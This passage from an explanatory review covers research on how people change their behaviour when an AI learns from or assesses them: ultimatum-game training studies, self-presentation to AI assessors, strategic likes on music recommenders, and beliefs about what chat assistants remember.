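Participants may have thought, "If I accept $2, the AI will think I'm happy with $2." But the training groups, unlike the control group, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round. Feeling watched might make people stricter about fairness, whatever they think the watcher will conclude. The researchers also didn't explain how the AI would learn. An AI that copied the participants would learn to reject unfair offers, which is different from learning to make fair ones.

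Later work by the same group makes it less likely that people reason carefully about the AI. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants were told that the AI would respond to their own or other people's proposals in a later session. Participants who expected to make proposals themselves should have accepted low offers, which would earn them money now and teach the AI to accept low offers later. Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers instead. The researchers attribute this to intuition rather than deliberation, although some participants may have wanted the AI to insist on fairness even at their own expense.

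*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had changed how they played while training an AI kept playing that way when they were later invited back and told that their choices would no longer train anything. Anyone who had rejected offers only to influence what the AI learned would have had no reason to keep doing so.

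These experiments show that people act differently when they know an AI is learning from them. This costs them money, so incentives alone don't explain it. But the experiments are weak evidence that people work out what the AI will believe.

### People who want to impress an AI

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports that people see AI as guided by reason and humans by emotion, and that they play the ultimatum game more rationally when they think their opponent is an AI. This belief could also affect how people present themselves to an AI that is judging them.

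In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) had 513 people imagine applying to a college, and told some that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. On 7-point scales, the AI group said they would approach a task more analytically (6.00 compared with 5.59) and less intuitively (4.20 compared with 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that their assessor valued analytical qualities (5.79 compared with 4.19).

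In a later experiment, 1,789 people applied to join a real pool of research participants by ranking eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, according to how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical qualities could add up to anything from 10, if they took the top four places, to 26, if they took the bottom four. The median total was 16 for people assessed by an algorithm and 18 for those assessed by a person, a small difference equivalent to moving one analytical quality up two places.

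Goergen and colleagues then tried to change this belief. They asked some people facing an algorithm to write down why they might be wrong about what it was good at judging. These people presented themselves much as others did to a human assessor, with a median of 20, compared with 18 for people who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In another experiment, the researchers told people it was a mistake to think an algorithm couldn't take account of emotion and intuition. Those people presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human.

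So a belief about the AI seems to drive the change. The incentive alone can't explain it, because everyone in an experiment had the same reason to do well. The exercises may also have had another effect. In a pretest, the first exercise closed only about half the gap between what people thought the algorithm valued and what they thought a person valued, yet in the main experiment it removed the whole difference in self-presentation. The wording may have led people to think the researchers didn't want analytical answers.

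The belief is also first-order, because it is about what the AI values. Applicants may also expect the AI to conclude that they are analytical, but being analytical is a trait, like writing well, not a belief or a goal. An applicant would need second-order theory of mind to worry that the AI will think they are trying to impress it, and to tone down their answers as a result. Goergen and colleagues did not test for this.

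### Likes that aren't about the song

A recommender chooses songs, videos or products for people based on what they did before. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that most users would simply pick what they like best and make little attempt to influence the system. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built.

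A naive user of a music recommender responds to each song in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. A strategic user chooses responses to maximise their total enjoyment over all the songs to come, based on what they believe about the algorithm. On a video platform, for example, a strategic user may skip a cat video they would enjoy to avoid a feed full of cats.

The 657 people in the analysis each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player picked every song at random, so participants' actions could not affect what they heard during the sessions. Before the second session, some were told that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest were told nothing. People in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second group.

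Separately, about half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end. The others thought the study was about the general public's taste in music. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

People told about listening time gave three fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing, although their instructions never mentioned likes. Cen and colleagues cite this against the objection that participants were just doing what the instructions seemed to ask. It suggests that people arrive with their own ideas about how such algorithms learn. However, if participants were adapting purely to get better songs, the information should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations than on those who didn't, and the effect was about the same. Some may have been acting out of habit or trying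 to help the researchers.

The experiment shows that people plan around what a recommender will do, but it doesn't show that they reason about its beliefs. They could follow a rule such as "If I like this song, I'll get more like it" without thinking that the recommender believes anything.

In written answers afterwards, one person described clicking away quickly from uninteresting content because "the algorithm may think I am interested", which is a second-order thought. Another gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band. Around 47% of participants described adapting to algorithms in everyday life, but this figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied widely. The question also included examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it.

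### What people think an assistant remembers

An assistant that keeps memories between conversations can build a much more detailed profile of its user than a music player can. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) reports on 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without the user asking, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. People may therefore know little about what an assistant has stored about them.

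People can also be wrong about how an AI's memory works. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) describes a substantial group of users who thought a model's memory lasted for only one conversation. Some users started a new chat to clear an instruction the model was stuck on, which wouldn't work if the model had saved that instruction to its long-term memory.

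Other people deliberately manage what an assistant believes about them. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of AI companions described deleting conversations to shape what the AI "knew" about them. Hiding a fact, such as where they work, takes only first-order theory of mind, but hiding a wish or an opinion takes second-order. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), only two participants described checking or correcting what an assistant knew about them. One had used a browser's developer tools to see what it remembered.

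Besides remembering what users say, an assistant can infer things they never stated. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, give the example of someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. A model could infer things about her job, her health and how she gets on with her manager. The researchers built a tool that draws such inferences from a person's ChatGPT history, and had 18 regular users judge 215 of them.

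The users were more often curious than upset. They were uncomfortable mainly when a conclusion about them was wrong, or when it was right but they didn't want the system to have it or use it. They minded advertisers using these conclusions much more than they minded the chatbot company using them.

This comes close to asking people how they feel about an AI's beliefs about them. But the conclusions came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT itself might not have drawn them. The users were also reacting to what they saw on the screen, so their reactions don't show what they had assumed beforehand.

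The evidence is less clear on whether an assistant's memory changes what people tell it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people whose assistant used memories did not report disclosing more than others, although they may have shared more personal details in the conversations themselves. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) links feeling remembered to deeper disclosure in the next session. But people also felt more remembered if they had enjoyed earlier conversations, so they may have opened up because they liked talking to the agent, not because of what they thought it knew. After the agent forgot things, one participant gave up on building a relationship with it and used it for speaking practice.

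### What this means for systems that learn from behaviour

A system that treats every choice as direct evidence of preference can misread all these people. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tries a new algorithm and sees more likes. The platform might conclude that people prefer the new recommendations, when they actually enjoy them less and are pressing "like" more often to steer the algorithm elsewhere. The platform's older data might not help either, because people produced it while adapting to a different algorithm.

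Data collected after people stop training an AI may not show how they would have behaved without the training, because they may keep rejecting unfair offers.

In hiring, such misreadings can change who gets the job. Goergen and colleagues asked people to describe how they approach tasks. On a 7-point scale for analytical thinking, people rated themselves 5.42 when assessment wasn't mentioned, 5.60 when they faced a human assessor and 5.85 when they faced an AI. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have been selected only when an AI was assessing them.

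Milli and Dragan's advice to take people literally doesn't extend to systems that assess people. Their proof assumes that the person and the machine share an objective, so a person who adapts to the machine is helping it. A job applicant may want the assessor to reach a false conclusion, which is easier if the assessor takes every answer literally.

Ruth and her assistant want the same outcome, so they have simpler options. She could tell it that one semicolon is fine but she doesn't want many. The assistant could also tell her what it has concluded from her edits, as the card-sorting learner does with its teacher, and let her correct it. It should also be careful about what it concludes when she hands over a task, since she may be testing it rather than trusting it.
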